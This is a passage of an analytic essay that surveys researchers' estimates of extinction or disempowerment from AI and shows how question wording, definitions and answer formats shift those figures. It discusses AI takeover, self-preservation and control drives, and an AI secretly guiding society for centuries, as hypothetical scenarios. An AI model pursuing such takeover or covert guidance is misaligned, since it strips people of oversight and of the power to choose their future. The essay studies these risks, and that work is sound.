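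AI Impacts asked another group how likely the same outcome was as a result of people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause, so the higher figure suggests that people's answers depend on what a question brings to mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

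AI Impacts also used the phrase "extremely bad" and gave human extinction as an example, according to its *FAQ*. Because extinction was an example rather than a definition, one researcher might include a worldwide dictatorship in that answer, while another might count only extinction.

The fourth survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, though researchers had answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and heard back from about 10%. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median had doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump that much when fairly few people change their minds.

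Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the lowest quarter of answers were 1% or less and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A median of 10% doesn't mean that most researchers think the chance is about 10%.

Other answers in the survey also varied greatly with the wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less in the venues AI Impacts drew its sample from.

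The question closest to covert guidance was about large-scale manipulation of public opinion over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio, 77% of researchers thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. These figures don't measure how likely researchers thought either scenario was. The manipulation scenario would also include a government using AI to manipulate voters, even if the AI had no aims of its own.

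Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements, including these:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% |
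| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% |

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals, that they could switch it off and that others exaggerated the danger. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to want to survive and gain control. None of the nine statements was about hidden guidance, but the one about switching AIs off depends on people first noticing bad behaviour.

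In Field's table, 63% of participants had at most heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that better explanations would help, but the survey can't show whether learning about the ideas makes people worry or worried people seek them out. Only ten participants were safety researchers, so their averages could easily change in a larger sample.

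Other panels considered different disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a study of 272 experts, including AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists, who rated risks anonymously, saw each other's reasoning and revised their answers. They judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

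A catastrophe in that study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single very destructive hurricane can cost more than $100 billion, so we can infer little about extinction from this result. IDM contrasts it with a tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, which put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. That figure may be lower partly because the question covered only extinction.

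The answer format can affect estimates even more than the definition does. In a 2023 test by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was about 750,000 times lower when people answered in the form "1 in X".

Cybernews ran a smaller survey of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% thought it highly plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Respondents could have taken "major risk" to mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction, so these answers aren't comparable with a 10% estimate of the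 chance of extinction.

None of these surveys asked how likely an AI was to secretly guide society for a long time. Some researchers may have counted that outcome as "permanent and severe disempowerment", but their answers don't separate it from extinction. Someone who thought extinction was 9% likely and hidden rule 1% likely would have answered 10%, as would someone who believed the reverse.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 language models answered the question about extinction or disempowerment, and their median answer was 10%. Language models learn from what people write, including articles about these surveys, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

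### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on training models after doing similar work at OpenAI. He wrote in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private.

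Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* reports that this was his own estimate, not the company's, and that he rated the risk from current models as low. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also estimated at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

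Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. His estimate may be closer to Hubinger's than it seems, because SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports it without a time limit. Someone could consistently expect a 12% chance of extinction in the next ten years and a 50% chance eventually.

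Irving and Nanda appear in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. SMARTmania reports that Palisade had published twelve interviews and admitted that its sample wasn't representative. It found participants through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams were overrepresented. Another participant, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

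These people know the newest systems well, so their warnings are worth taking seriously. But nobody can tell from how a model behaves this year what a superintelligence would want. Their estimates also leave out the outcomes between safety and extinction. For instance, we can't tell from Hubinger's figure how likely he thinks it is that an AI would take control and keep people alive.

In a more cautious paper from the same month, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn that losing control of AI could lead, at the extreme, to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Its signatories include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They call the possible effects uncertain and give no probability for either outcome. "Marginalization" could describe open rule, covert guidance or people gradually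 losing their influence.

### Facts, values and words

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could investigate, such as whether self-improvement will level off, as the essay in *Persuasion* claims. Chan and colleagues use a measure of whether better AI adds research capacity faster than new discoveries become harder to make. If this measure is above 1, progress would keep speeding up once AI did all the research. Past data gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas, but the data are too limited to settle the question, and a shortage of computing power could still slow progress.

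Whether training makes an AI care slightly about people is also an empirical question, and Soares and Greenblatt disagree about it more than they disagree about values. Franzen's claim that great intelligence brings respect for humanity is empirical too. If it is true, more capable AIs will value people more, whatever their developers train them to do. Experiments on today's models offer only hints about either question.

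Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. Suppose everybody knew that an AI would secretly guide humanity for a thousand years, and that people would be healthy, peaceful and mostly content. Some would welcome this as the best outcome available, while others would call it a catastrophe because people had lost the power to choose their future. More evidence about AI wouldn't settle this, because the two groups disagree about how much self-government is worth.

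Values also affect what people want to do about a risk. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, 51% of researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, but only 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI development went more slowly. If similar people answered both questions, at least one in six saw a risk of 10% or more but didn't prefer a slower pace. They may value AI's benefits highly, though some may doubt that a slower pace would make anyone safer.

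Much of the disagreement is about what words mean. Axios notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that civilisation could collapse without humans going extinct, because scattered groups may survive without modern institutions. Someone who thinks an AI takeover has a 40% chance of happening, and that a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone, could honestly put the chance of doom at either 40% or 10%.

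Lists of estimates hide such differences. The conference version of Amadori and colleagues' paper reproduces a list of estimates of the risk of extinction from losing control of superintelligence. It puts Yudkowsky above 95%, Christiano at 50% and LeCun at 0%. But in a 2023 post, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The list also gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 10–25%, but that range includes deliberate misuse by people.

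A better survey would first ask how likely AIs are to gain effectively all power over human affairs. It would then ask respondents to divide 100 points among four outcomes that might follow: extinction, open rule with survivors, lasting covert guidance, and an AI that leaves people alone. It would also need to specify a date, since one outcome could later turn into another.
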